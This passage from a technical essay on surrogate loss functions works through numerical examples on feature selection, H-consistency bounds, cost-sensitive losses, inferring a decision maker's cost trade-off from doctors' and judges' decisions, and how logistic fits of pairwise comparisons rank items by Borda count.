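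The clear and ambiguous patients have a pooled posterior of 0.08, so their best weighted logistic score with c = 0.1 is ln(0.072/0.092), or about −0.25. The doctor therefore leaves them untreated. This decision also minimizes the true loss for the pooled group, so the surrogate adds nothing to the excess risk from the missing information.

Laidlaw and Russell say that surrogate losses invalidate their results for all restricted decision makers who face uncertainty. This is too pessimistic for someone who ignores some features but can use any rule based on the rest. The warning is fair for a doctor who assigns points to each reading and adds them up, because the points for a given heart rate affect the score of every patient with that heart rate, whatever their blood pressure.

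### Choosing which feature to see

In the harmless case, the features were fixed in advance. Now suppose that a hospital can afford only one of two tests and picks the one with the lower surrogate risk. The two possible diagnoses are equally common, and either error has a loss of 1. Test A gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Test B reveals the correct answer for half of the patients and gives no information about the rest.

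With test A, the best rule follows the result and errs on 20 per cent of patients. With test B, the hospital has to guess for half of the patients and gets half of those guesses wrong, so it errs on 25 per cent of patients. We can compare the surrogates in the same way, by finding the lowest expected loss at each test result and averaging over results.

| Loss | Lowest loss at posterior q | Test A | Test B | Preferred |
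|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | min(q, 1 − q) | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |
| Hinge | 2 min(q, 1 − q) | 0.40 | 0.50 | A |
| Logistic (natural logs) | −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) | 0.50 | 0.35 | B |
| Squared | 4q(1 − q) | 0.64 | 0.50 | B |
| Exponential | 2√(q(1 − q)) | 0.80 | 0.50 | B |

All four surrogates are calibrated, and minimizing any of them after either test leads to the best decisions. But when the test must also be chosen, minimizing three of them selects the wrong one, which leads to five extra errors per 100 patients. The logistic loss, for example, falls a lot when a patient's posterior moves from 0.8 to 1, even though the decision stays the same. The hinge loss selects the right test because its minimum is always exactly twice that of the true loss.

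Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences*, explain the pattern in general. They had in mind problems such as networks of sensors, where each sensor must compress its measurement before sending it and someone has to design the compression and the decision rule together. For each value z of the feature, let μ(z) be the probability that the feature is z and y = 1, and let π(z) be the probability that it is z and y = 0. The lowest attainable risk of a surrogate Φ can then be written as minus an f-divergence:

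lowest risk = −Σ π(z) f(μ(z)/π(z)), where f(u) = −inf over scores s of [Φ(−s) + uΦ(s)].

An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, using a convex function f of their ratio. Each surrogate loss corresponds to one f-divergence, though many surrogates can share the same one. A lower surrogate risk therefore means that the feature separates the two diagnoses better, as measured by that surrogate's f-divergence. The hinge loss and the true loss both correspond to the variational distance, the exponential loss to the Hellinger distance, and the logistic loss to capacitory discrimination.

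Two losses are universally equivalent if they rank every pair of features in the same order, whatever the distribution. Nguyen and colleagues show that a surrogate outside the true loss's equivalence class cannot be relied on to find the best combination of feature and rule, however much data there is. Under standard technical conditions, surrogates inside the class can be relied on to find it with enough data. The class includes the hinge loss but not the logistic or exponential losses, so it is smaller than the class of calibrated surrogates. *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* (2016) extends the analysis to problems with more than two classes.

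The logistic loss selects test B, which can be a reasonable choice. Nguyen and colleagues cite a result by Blackwell that if one feature has a larger f-divergence than another, it gives fewer errors for some base rate of the two answers. Test B gives fewer errors than test A whenever one of the diagnoses has a base rate above 60 per cent. Unequal costs can also favour B. If the diagnoses are equally common, B is better when c is below 0.4 or above 0.6, so the doctor with c = 0.1 should choose it. Someone who doesn't yet know the costs might reasonably choose B too. But if the costs are known and nearly equal, the logistic loss selects the wrong test.

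The hinge ranks features correctly when the learner can use any function of the chosen feature. If the learner must also use a linear score, as in the three-point example, minimizing the hinge can still lead to the wrong rule.

### Bounds for a restricted class, and the minimizability gap

The ceilings on true excess risk for an unrestricted learner came from comparing its score at each observation with the best score there. With a restricted class, no single function may achieve the best score everywhere. An H-consistency bound accounts for this through the minimizability gap, which for any loss is

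The minimizability gap is the lowest risk that any single function in H, the set of functions available to the learner, can achieve, minus the average over x of the lowest expected loss at x when a function in H may be chosen separately for each x.

The gap is the extra risk from having to use one function for every point. In the three-point example, each point has some linear score with zero hinge loss there, so the second quantity is zero. The lowest hinge risk of a single linear score is 0.8, so the gap for the hinge loss is 0.8. By the same reasoning, the gap for the true loss is 0.2.

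For the hinge loss and linear scores of any size, averaging over observations gives

true excess + true gap ≤ surrogate excess + surrogate gap,

with both excesses measured from the best that H allows. For the hinge minimiser in the example, the left side is 0.2 + 0.2 and the right side is 0 + 0.8. The inequality holds, but it only promises that the true excess is at most 0.6, even though the learner has minimised the surrogate perfectly. For other surrogates, the function ψ from the earlier ceilings goes around the left side.

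Zhong presents these bounds as more informative than asymptotic guarantees because they apply to a learner that only approximately minimises the surrogate. Zhong also uses the gaps to compare surrogates. When the surrogate gap is zero, which happens if one function in H is best at every observation, the bound is as good as it was for an unrestricted learner.

The gap differs from approximation error. Suppose a learner can set each score to any value between −1 and 1. At an observation with q = 1, the lowest exponential loss is then e^(−1), about 0.37, instead of zero. This adds to the surrogate's approximation error but not to the gap, because a single function can reach the best allowed score at every observation.

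A positive gap also doesn't prove that minimizing the surrogate gives the wrong rule. In the example of the doctor with two readings, the weighted hinge loss has a gap of 0.060 and the true loss has a gap of 0.030, because the clear and ambiguous patients have to share a score. When the surrogate excess is zero, the bound on the true excess within the class is 0.030, but the doctor's actual excess is zero. Redefining x to contain only the two readings removes both gaps, so the bound becomes exact.

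Nobody can observe the gap or the surrogate excess directly, but their sum can't exceed the surrogate risk, which the learner can estimate. If the hinge risk on new data is 0.03, the true excess is at most 0.03, whatever the gap. But if the hinge risk is 0.8, the learner might have found the best rule in the class or missed it by a wide margin.

### More than two classes

With two classes, a calibrated convex surrogate finds a perfect linear rule if one exists. Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency Versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, show that this can fail with more than two classes. They consider a loss due to Crammer and Singer, which penalises a case unless the correct class outscores every rival by a margin. When some set of linear scores classifies the data perfectly, this loss finds a perfect classifier, although it is not calibrated in general. A multiclass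 version of the boosting method LogitBoost does not find one on such data, although it is calibrated.

A surrogate loss can lead a learner to miss a perfect rule that it could have chosen. Suppose that x is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, that each value has its own correct class, and that the frequencies are 25, 22.5, 5, 22.5 and 25 per cent. If class k has the linear score kx − k²/2, the highest score always picks the right class. Suppose instead that the learner fits a separate linear score for each class against all the others, using the logistic loss. The other classes lie symmetrically on either side of the middle class, so a slope doesn't reduce its loss, and its best score is constant at ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. The best score for the class at x = 1 is about 0.60x − 1.47. At x = 0 this is −1.47, which is higher than −2.94, so the learner never chooses the middle class and errs on 5 per cent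 of cases.

The training method treats each score as an estimate of its class's probability, but a linear score can't represent a probability that peaks in the middle. *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* attributes this failure to the choice of score functions and derives a different set with which the one-against-the-rest hinge and logistic losses recover the true linear model. Sometimes, then, the right fix is to keep the loss and change the set of functions over which the learner minimises it.

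### Costs in the loss, again

For an unrestricted learner, weighting the logistic loss by cost gives the same rule as training on the unweighted loss and moving the threshold afterwards. In a restricted class, the two methods can give different rules. In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2026) study a class that contains the best decision rule but cannot represent the posterior probabilities.

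Their main example has two features. The two correct decisions are equally common, and x₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. Given x₂, the feature x₁ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation x₂ and a mean of x₂ if the correct decision is 1, or −x₂ if it is 0. The posterior probability then has log-odds of 2x₁/x₂, and the best rule is to decide 1 when

x₁ ≥ (x₂/2) ln(c/(1 − c)).

The boundary is a straight line through the origin, so a linear score can represent it. With c = 1/6, the rule is to decide 1 when x₁ ≥ −0.80x₂. But a linear score trained as if both errors were equally bad depends only on x₁, because the problem is symmetric between the two decisions. Changing its threshold shifts a vertical boundary but can't tilt it. If a false positive has a loss of 1 and a false negative has a loss of 5, the average loss per case is 0.30 for the best rule and about 0.35 for the best vertical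 boundary, and more data would not close this difference.

Putting the costs in the loss lets the learner choose the tilt, but it does not guarantee the right one. Finocchiaro and colleagues give a four-point counterexample for the weighted logistic loss with c = 0.3:

| Observation (x₁, x₂) | Probability | Posterior q | Best decision | Learner's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
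| (−1, 3) | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0.05 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |

The score x₁ + x₂ gives the best decision at all four points. The weighted logistic loss instead selects about 0.677x₁ + 0.204x₂, which is slightly negative at (−1, 3), where the score should be positive. The two common observations dominate the fit, so the selected rule has better-sized scores for them but the wrong sign at a rare one. The resulting scaled loss is small, about 0.006.

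Finocchiaro and colleagues study a family of piecewise linear losses that includes the weighted hinge. They show that minimising one of these losses leads to the best rule if the class contains the best of all possible rules and can come arbitrarily close to scores of exactly −1 and 1. Plain linear scores do not meet the second condition, so Finocchiaro and colleagues pass them through an S-shaped function that keeps them between −1 and 1. The unweighted hinge loss for a mistake is then at most 2, however extreme the observation.

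This change would also fix the three-point example, which the theorem does not cover because no linear rule there is perfect. With the scores capped, the lowest possible hinge risk is 0.4, and the learner can approach it only with steeper and steeper versions of the best rule. However, the hinge loss of a capped score is twice the sigmoid loss, which is not convex. The learner gets a surrogate closer to the true loss but loses the guarantee that any local minimum is global.

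The experiments compare four ways of training linear models on 500 examples. The tuned version of the unweighted logistic loss uses validation data to adjust the threshold, or the class weights when there are three classes. The figures are average costs over 100 random seeds, so lower is better.

| Task | Logistic, no costs | Logistic, tuned afterwards | Weighted logistic | Piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
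| Synthetic example, 2 classes | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.364 | 0.353 |
| German credit, 2 classes | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| Student performance, 3 classes | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| Diabetes, 3 classes | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.716 |

(The synthetic costs make sense only if a false positive costs 1 and a false negative 5. On the scale of 1/6 and 5/6 printed beside them, always deciding 1 would cost just 0.083.)

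On the two-class tasks, both cost-sensitive losses beat tuning afterwards by more than the standard errors, which are at most 0.020. The three-class results give weaker support to the paper's claim that cost-sensitive losses "consistently outperform" the alternatives, because on both tasks the plain logistic loss without any tuning is within the standard errors of the cost-sensitive losses. The weighted logistic loss is also limited with three classes because it has only one weight per class, so different cost tables can produce the same weights.

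More data helps show whether errors come from the limited class of rules or from too few examples. With 10,000 synthetic examples, the piecewise linear loss reaches 0.304, close to the theoretical minimum of 0.30, while the tuned logistic loss reaches only 0.391. With all 4,424 student records, the piecewise linear loss also does clearly better, at 0.584 against 0.624. But on the full diabetes data, with more than 250,000 records, the tuned logistic loss does better, at 0.655 against 0.675. The paper suggests that the smoothness of the logistic loss may help there, but doesn't test this.

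When Finocchiaro and colleagues replace the linear models with a four-layer neural network, the differences between the losses shrink, as one would expect if limited capacity causes them. A team with a small model and fixed costs therefore has good reason to put the costs in the loss, at least for two-class decisions. If the costs may change, or if users with different costs share the model, moving the threshold is more convenient, but it may not give the best rule a small model can represent.

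## Inferring a person's priorities when the person may be minimising a surrogate

Doctors rarely write down c, which describes how they weigh missed heart attacks against unnecessary treatment, so it usually has to be inferred from their decisions. Inverse decision theory does this by assuming that the doctor minimises the true loss. If the doctor minimises a surrogate instead, the estimate can be far off.

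### Reading c from the decisions

A person who minimises the true loss and can use any rule decides 1 when q(x) is above c and 0 when it is below. The observer therefore works out q(x) for each case and looks for the value at which the decisions switch. If a doctor left a patient with q = 0.08 untreated and treated one with q = 0.13, c lies between those two values. Further decisions can only narrow the interval. Laidlaw and Russell take the idea from earlier medical work and add the first analysis of how many decisions the observer needs.

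Their Theorem 4.2 depends on how often cases fall close to the threshold. Suppose that a case has a probability of at least pε of falling within ε above c, and the same probability of falling within ε below it. The number p is roughly the density of posterior probabilities around c. Any value of c that fits the observed decisions is then within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of decisions m satisfies

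m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε).

If the posteriors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1. For a precision of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, m must be at least 3.69/0.05, or about 74 decisions.

The proof only needs one case just above the threshold c and one just below it, because c must then lie between them. A single case misses the window of width 0.05 above c with probability 0.95, so 74 cases all miss it with probability 0.95⁷⁴, or about 0.022. The same is true of the window below c, so the probability that all the cases miss at least one of the two windows is at most 0.045.

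Increasing precision takes more decisions than increasing confidence. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent takes 106 decisions, while halving ε takes 148. If posteriors near c are ten times rarer, the observer needs 738. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can reduce the number of decisions needed by more than a constant factor, but the constant is large. With the figures above, their lower bound only rules out succeeding with five decisions or fewer.

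When every posterior is 0 or 1, no case is near the threshold, so a person with c = 0.3 and a person with c = 0.7 make the same decisions and no amount of data can tell them apart. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Neither someone who cares more about public health nor someone who cares more about freedom of movement would quarantine this traveller, but they would disagree about a traveller with some symptoms and no test.

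Some uncertainty isn't always enough to determine c exactly, either. The emergency-room doctor's patients have posteriors of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.7, and the doctor treats the last two groups. This shows only that c is above 0.02 and at most 0.2, so a missed heart attack could be from 4 to almost 49 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Observing more patients from the same three groups would not narrow the range.

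The informative cases, those near the threshold, are also hard to learn from. Laidlaw and Russell point out that people probably find these decisions the hardest, and that some methods for asking people about their preferences deliberately favour easy questions. The two options also have almost the same expected cost near the threshold, so a person has little to gain from choosing the better one.

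### People who use only some rules

The doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate can't tell patients with q = 0.02 from those with q = 0.2, and treats only those with q = 0.7. An observer who plots the decisions against the full posteriors sees a switch between 0.2 and 0.7, and wrongly concludes that c is above 0.2, when it is 0.1. The observer should have used the probabilities the doctor could work out from the two readings, which were 0.08 for the first two groups combined and 0.7 for the third. These place c between 0.08 and 0.7, a wide interval that contains the true value.

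Laidlaw and Russell extend this correction to other restricted rule classes. For each case, they find the value of c at which the best rule in the class stops deciding 1, which they call the induced posterior probability. The observer then looks for the point on that scale where the decisions switch. The method requires that raising c never turns a decision from 0 to 1. If this holds and the observer knows the class, the formula that gave 74 decisions still applies, with p now the density of induced posterior probabilities.

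When the observer doesn't know the class, the number of decisions in Laidlaw and Russell's guarantee grows instead with 1/ε², so halving ε can quadruple it. If the person ignores some features, the number of decisions grows in proportion to the number of features used, but only with the logarithm of the number available.

Sometimes the problem has no solution. In one example, a case has two features that are always both positive or both negative. One person looks only at the first feature and has c = 0.4, and another looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. The best rule for each of them is to decide 1 when their feature is at least zero, so they agree on every case. Theorem 4.10 excludes such coincidences with a smoothness condition, under which two classes cannot agree perfectly at one value of c and disagree as soon as c changes.

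### Which results survive a surrogate

In their section on people with restricted decision rules, Laidlaw and Russell consider surrogate minimisation as another way a person can be suboptimal, but set it aside on the grounds that, for reasonable surrogates, "this is no different from minimizing the true loss". Their appendix proves this equivalence for a person who can use any score function, but a summary table there shows that the results for people with restricted rules facing uncertainty no longer hold under surrogate minimisation. The table is more accurate than the main text's claim, but it needs some corrections.

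| Person and problem | Laidlaw and Russell's verdict under a surrogate | Corrected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any score function, uncertain decisions | c can still be inferred | True if the surrogate is differentiable at zero |
| Restricted rules, uncertain decisions | The guarantees are lost | They survive if the person only ignores features |
| No uncertainty | c still cannot be inferred | True if some available rule is always right; otherwise the decisions can carry information about c, and a surrogate can distort it |

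Someone who does nothing more than ignore some features makes the same decisions under a calibrated surrogate as under the true loss, so an observer can use the same theorems in either case. This is true even if the person used a surrogate to choose the features, because Theorem 4.10 holds regardless of why the person looks at some features and not others.

The conclusion about decisions without uncertainty can be wrong when no available rule is always right, as in the three-point example. Under the true loss, a person limited to linear scores has two sensible options. Always deciding 1 gives a loss of 0.4c, and deciding 1 only at x = 0.5 gives a loss of 0.2(1 − c). The person should therefore always decide 1 if c is below 1/3, and decide 1 only at x = 0.5 if c is above 1/3. The decisions then reveal something about c, even though x determines the correct decision in every case. But a person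 who minimises the hinge loss with c = 0.5 also always decides 1, and an observer who assumes the true loss would wrongly conclude that c is at most 1/3.

(The formal impossibility result is unaffected, because it claims only that c can't be inferred for some rule class, and the class of all rules will do.)

### When the right rule is available but the right score is not

A surrogate can mislead the observer even when the person's rule class contains the best rule. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let q(x) = x. The person decides 1 when a linear score f(x) = wx + b is at least zero. The best rule is to decide 1 when x ≥ c, which the score x − c produces. Someone who minimised the true loss over linear scores would pick that rule, and the observer would recover c.

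Now suppose that the person chooses w and b by minimising the cost-weighted squared loss,

∫ [(1 − c)x(1 − f(x))² + c(1 − x)(1 + f(x))²] dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b and w are both zero. Writing v(x) = (1 − c)x + c(1 − x) for the total weight on a case at x, this gives

∫ [v(x)f(x) − (x − c)] dx = 0 and ∫ x[v(x)f(x) − (x − c)] dx = 0.

These are the normal equations of a weighted least-squares fit. Doing the integrals and clearing fractions turns them into

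3b + (2 − c)w = 3 − 6c
(4 − 2c)b + (3 − 2c)w = 4 − 6c,

with the solution w = 12c(1 − c)/D and b = (1 − 8c + 6c²)/D, where D = 1 + 2c − 2c². The score is zero at x = −b/w, so the decisions switch at

x* = 1/2 − (1 − 2c) / (12c(1 − c)).

If x* is negative, the person decides 1 everywhere. The last two columns of the table below give the ratio of the cost of a false negative to the cost of a false positive, (1 − c)/c. The observer treats the switch point as c.

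| True c | Fitted score | Switch | True cost ratio | Ratio the observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2x − 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 1.775x − 0.606 | 0.341 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 1.219x − 0.052 | 0.042 | 5.7 | 22.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.915x + 0.220 | none, always 1 | 9 | no upper limit |

With c = 0.15, the observer overstates the person's aversion to false negatives by a factor of four. With c = 0.10, the person appears not to mind false positives at all.

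A straight-line score could have given this person the best rule, but it can't match the score that minimises the expected squared loss at each x. That score is (x − c)/v(x), which is a curve unless c = 0.5. For c = 0.1, it climbs steeply from −1 at x = 0 to zero at x = 0.1 and 0.8 at x = 0.5, then flattens out towards 1. The weight v(x) is also nine times as large at x = 1 as at x = 0, so errors in the flat upper part count more, and the fitted line stays above zero at the lowest values of x, where the decision should have changed.

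Laidlaw and Russell's summary does not quite fit this person. The person's decision rule could be optimal among those available, but the equivalence Laidlaw and Russell prove for surrogates does not apply because it assumes the person can choose any score function.

The direction of the error depends on c. The switch is in the right place when c is 0.5, or about 0.21 or 0.79. Between 0.21 and 0.5 it is too high, by at most about 0.042. Below 0.21 it is too low, and below about 0.14 it disappears. Collecting more decisions doesn't correct the error. With c = 0.15, an observer who sees 74 decisions will put c below 0.093 at least 95 per cent of the time, and further data will only concentrate the estimate around 0.042.

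A person who switches at x* instead of c has little reason to notice, because the excess risk is small. In this population it is (x* − c)²/2, which for c = 0.15 is 0.006, on top of an unavoidable 0.064. An excess risk of up to 0.005 allows a switch anywhere within 0.1 of c, so we learn little about c from showing that someone's decisions are nearly optimal. Laidlaw and Russell prove more generally that, in some problems, no number of decisions identifies c if the observer knows only that the person's risk is within some fixed amount of the minimum.

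The error could also affect the test for discrimination that Laidlaw and Russell propose as one use of the method. They suggest estimating c separately for each group, such as patients with and without insurance, and checking whether the estimates are equal. For example, a doctor might have c = 0.15 for everyone but fit a separate linear score to each group by minimising the weighted squared loss. If posteriors are uniform between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0 and 0.5 in the other, the doctor's decision switches at posteriors of 0.042 and 0.180 respectively. The test would correctly detect that the doctor treats equally sick patients differently, but it would wrongly imply that the doctor's priorities differ between the groups.

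### Evidence from doctors and judges

Differences between real decision makers are hard to attribute to c. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, observe that standard approaches explain such differences by preferences alone. Their framework, which they apply to radiologists, lets both preferences and diagnostic skill vary. They find that when cases reach decision makers more or less at random, the two "may be partially identified", meaning that the data can narrow the range of each without necessarily fixing its value. Skill matters because doctors with the same c can treat patients at different rates. In the emergency-room example, both doctors have c = 0.1, but the one with all the tests treats 40 per cent of patients and the one with two readings treats 10 per cent.

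Some evidence suggests that simple rules describe judges' decisions well. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release a defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail. Decision trees with at most five levels of questions, about matters such as age and pending cases, reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the figures exclude the cases that no good tree could explain, which made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's cases. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of all cases, so always predicting a refusal would do quite well.

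Manchanda and colleagues found that the magistrates' rules differed substantially. A model trained on one magistrate predicted another's decisions poorly. In matched similar cases, a magistrate reached the same outcome 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. An observer would therefore need to identify a separate rule class for each person, which is the harder version of the inference problem. If magistrates are limited to short trees, the limit does more than make them ignore some features, so a surrogate could change their decisions. But a short tree that describes a person's decisions doesn't show whether the person could have used a longer one, or which loss led to those decisions.

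The observer's posterior probabilities may also differ from the judge's. Manchanda and colleagues checked the hearing records for a sample of the unexplained cases. All involved a data error, charges from outside the county, or details the magistrate mentioned but the dataset lacked. Risk scores from an assessment tool are not a safe substitute for the judge's probabilities. In think-aloud interviews for *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), judges looked first at the charge class and a violence flag, not the risk scores. One said they never looked at the tool's recommendations when deciding, while others described deferring to them.

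*Man and machine* (2026) separates two sources of wrong predictions by judges: irrelevant signals they pick up, and the way they turn information into a forecast. It adds that decisions to release or jail someone often involve considerations besides the risk of reoffending. An observer who measures only that risk would mistake a judge who gives weight to retribution or deterrence for one with a different c. Outcomes are also missing for jailed defendants, because nobody learns what they would have done after release. For bail decisions, *Man and machine* describes a partial remedy that estimates these outcomes using the random assignment of cases to judges who differ in leniency.

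It is sometimes possible to separate a judge's mistakes from the judge's priorities. If a judge releases one group of defendants and detains another that is less risky on the same information, no single value of c can explain both decisions. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives conditions under which data on real decisions can reveal systematic prediction mistakes, and derives a statistical test. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, quotes the paper's estimate that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make such mistakes about the risk of misconduct. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) applied the same framework to the risk that defendants fail to appear in court. Its report lists the other explanations that any claim of a prediction mistake must rule out, namely the judge's own preferences and information missing from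 the data.

A test based on contradictions can fail to detect a surrogate. The person with c = 0.15 who switches at 0.042 orders all cases correctly by risk and behaves exactly like someone who minimises the true loss with c = 0.042, so their choices within that one population contain no contradiction.

### What an observer can do

An observer who knows the person's surrogate and the set of scores the person can use can correct the bias. For the linear score and squared loss, x* rises steadily with c, so each switch point between 0 and 1 corresponds to one value of c. For example, a switch at x* = 0.042 implies c = 0.15. If the person always decides 1, the observer learns only that c is at most about 0.14.

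The observer usually has to guess the surrogate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that inferring rewards from behaviour can be highly brittle when the assumed model of human behaviour is wrong. It proposes watching people perform tasks whose rewards are already known, and using the results either to fit a model of their behaviour or to learn directly how behaviour maps to rewards. For a yes-or-no decision, this would mean telling people the cost of each error and recording where they switch answers. The costs must vary across the test, because a test with only equal costs would miss the problem with the person in the worked example, who switches at exactly the right point when c = 0.5.

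*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more tolerant approach. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a sequence of actions, and the paper allows the demonstrator to be slightly mistaken about the objective, provided that a nearby reward explains the behaviour. It concludes that the inferred reward carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own. The theory assumes that demonstrators choose somewhat randomly, so it excludes deterministic ones like the threshold users discussed here. Its tolerance is also more useful for imitating a person than for learning their priorities. For the person with c = 0.15, a value of 0.042 describes their decisions perfectly but misstates what they care about.

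Observing the same person in a different population can show whether they minimise the true loss or a surrogate. Someone who minimises the true loss over these rules switches at c wherever cases fall on both sides of it. The person with the fitted line switches at 0.042 when the posteriors are uniform between 0 and 1, but at 0.180 when they are uniform between 0 and 0.5. The person with c = 0.10 always decides 1 in the first population and switches at 0.093 in the second. With c fixed, minimising the squared loss with a linear score produces both changes, while minimising the true loss produces neither.

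This test works only if the person refits the score to the new population. A doctor who moves to another hospital and keeps the old rule will show no change and so would wrongly pass. A doctor who is still adjusting may show a change that will not last. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal people, including Laidlaw and Russell's, assumes that the person's behaviour stays fixed over time. A real change in costs, such as a shortage of beds, would also move the point at which the doctor switches decisions.

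If the surrogate remains unknown, the observer should report a range for c. Suppose x is again uniform between 0 and 1 and the decisions switch at 0.30. The estimate of c is 0.30 if the person minimises the true loss, and about 0.27 or 0.25 if the person fits a linear score by the weighted squared loss or the weighted hinge loss, respectively. The cost ratio is then between 2.3 and 3.0, which may be precise enough for many purposes. For a switch at 0.042, the range is much wider, because the estimate is 0.042 under the true loss and 0.15 under the squared loss. The hinge loss is ruled out in this case, because someone who minimises it with a linear score always decides 1 when c is below 0.2 and otherwise switches at 0.25 or higher.

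The observer's fitting method adds to the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) addresses the general problem of estimating an objective from observed decisions. One common method minimises the distance between the observed decisions and the optimal ones, and another minimises how much worse the observed decisions score than the optimal ones. The paper notes that different fitting losses yield different estimates, and argues that reporting uncertainty is therefore important.

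Some policy decisions don't need a single value of c. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) evaluates judges' pretrial decisions over a grid of possible costs for an unnecessarily harsh decision and for a bad outcome after release. For each pair of costs, it estimates the share of cases in which cash bail would be the best decision. A court that disagrees about the costs can then see whether the disagreement would change the best decision.

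## From pairwise comparisons to a ranking

Predicting which of two items a person will prefer is a decision like the doctor's, with c = 0.5 because both mistakes cost the same. If a learner could score every pair separately, any calibrated surrogate would lead it to predict the majority's preference each time. A ranking doesn't allow that. The learner gives each item one score, and the differences then depend on each other:

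Δ(A, C) = Δ(A, B) + Δ(B, C).

Scores for three items give three pairwise differences, but only two of them are independent. With twenty items, only 19 of the 190 differences are independent. Even a learner that can choose any score function is therefore limited to certain rules for deciding pairs. As with linear scores, minimizing a calibrated surrogate over such a restricted class can lead to the wrong rule.

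The logistic loss avoids this problem when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Its best score difference for each pair is the log-odds of the preference, which under the model equals the difference between the true scores. If the true scores are 2, 1 and 0, for example, the best differences are 1 for each neighboring pair and 2 for the first and last items. Because these add up, one set of scores is best for every pair at once, and the order is right however often people compare each pair, as long as the comparisons connect all the items. The same is true of the exponential loss, whose best differences are half as large. For the squared loss, the best differences are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which do not add up even though the model holds, so no set of scores is best for every pair. Minimizing the squared loss still gives the right order here if people compare all pairs equally often.

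### The majority's favourite in second place

Suppose that A, B and C are answers to the same question. B and C are identical except that C contains an obvious slip, and A is in a different style. People prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time, A to C 55 per cent of the time, and B to C 99 per cent of the time. They compare all three pairs equally often.

The order A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, so no order has a lower misranking loss. Its misranking probabilities for the three pairs add up to 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.91. Minimizing the logistic loss nevertheless puts B first.

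To see why, write p_ij for the share of people who prefer item i to item j, s_i for the score of item i, and σ(z) for the Bradley–Terry probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting the scores means maximising the sum over pairs of

p_ij ln σ(s_i − s_j) + p_ji ln σ(s_j − s_i).

The slope of this expression with respect to s_i is p_ij − σ(s_i − s_j). At the maximum, the slopes for each item add up to zero, which gives one equation per item:

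Σ_j p_ij = Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j).

The left side is the item's total win rate against the others, known as its Borda count. The right side is the total win rate that the model predicts. If one item has a higher score than another, the model predicts that it wins more often against every third item and wins more than half of their own match-ups. Its predicted total is therefore higher, and since the two sides are equal, so is its Borda count. The logistic fit therefore always sorts items by Borda count when all pairs are equally common.

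The Borda counts are 1.10 for A, 1.44 for B and 0.46 for C. With C's score set to zero, the fitted scores are 0.97 for A and 1.48 for B.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 99% | 81% |

The fit matches each item's total but none of the individual pairs. Its order, B, A, C, has misranking probabilities that add up to 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.01 = 1.01, which is 0.10 above the minimum. The excess comes from the lopsided pair, B and C. Fitting that pair alone would put B 4.60 above C, while fitting either of the other pairs alone would put A only 0.20 ahead. Raising B reduces the large loss on the lopsided pair, and ranking B above A adds only a small loss because those two are nearly even.

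Switching to another common surrogate doesn't help. The squared loss also ranks by Borda count when the pairs are equally common. The exponential loss also puts B first, with a score of 0.81 to A's 0.51. The hinge loss gives A and B the same score, so their order depends on how the learner breaks ties.

### The order depends on who meets whom

Since A, B, C agrees with every majority, it remains the best order however often people compare each pair. The logistic order has no such stability. If people compare A with B more than 4.4 times as often as they compare each of the other pairs, A moves into first place. (At exactly 4.4 times, A and B tie.)

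Dataset designers often draw both items in a pair at random from a common pool. The fitted scores then rank items by their win rate against a random draw from that pool. In the example, A comes first if C makes up less than about 10 per cent of the draws, and B comes first if C makes up more. The number of copies of C in the pool therefore determines whether A or B comes first, even though C itself doesn't rank first under any of these rules.

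Comparing the observed and fitted shares for each pair reveals the problem if each pair has enough comparisons. It takes about 400 comparisons of A and B for an observed share of 55 per cent to be two standard errors above an even split, but far fewer to detect the gap between 55 per cent and the fitted 37 per cent. If each pair has only one comparison, this check requires grouping similar pairs.

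Bradley–Terry and related models often fit real comparisons poorly. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking* cites work showing this as far back as 1959, and argues for ranking by Borda count directly. But a poor fit does not by itself make the order wrong. When all pairs are equally common, the logistic order is wrong only if the majority prefers one item to another whose total win rate is at least as high.

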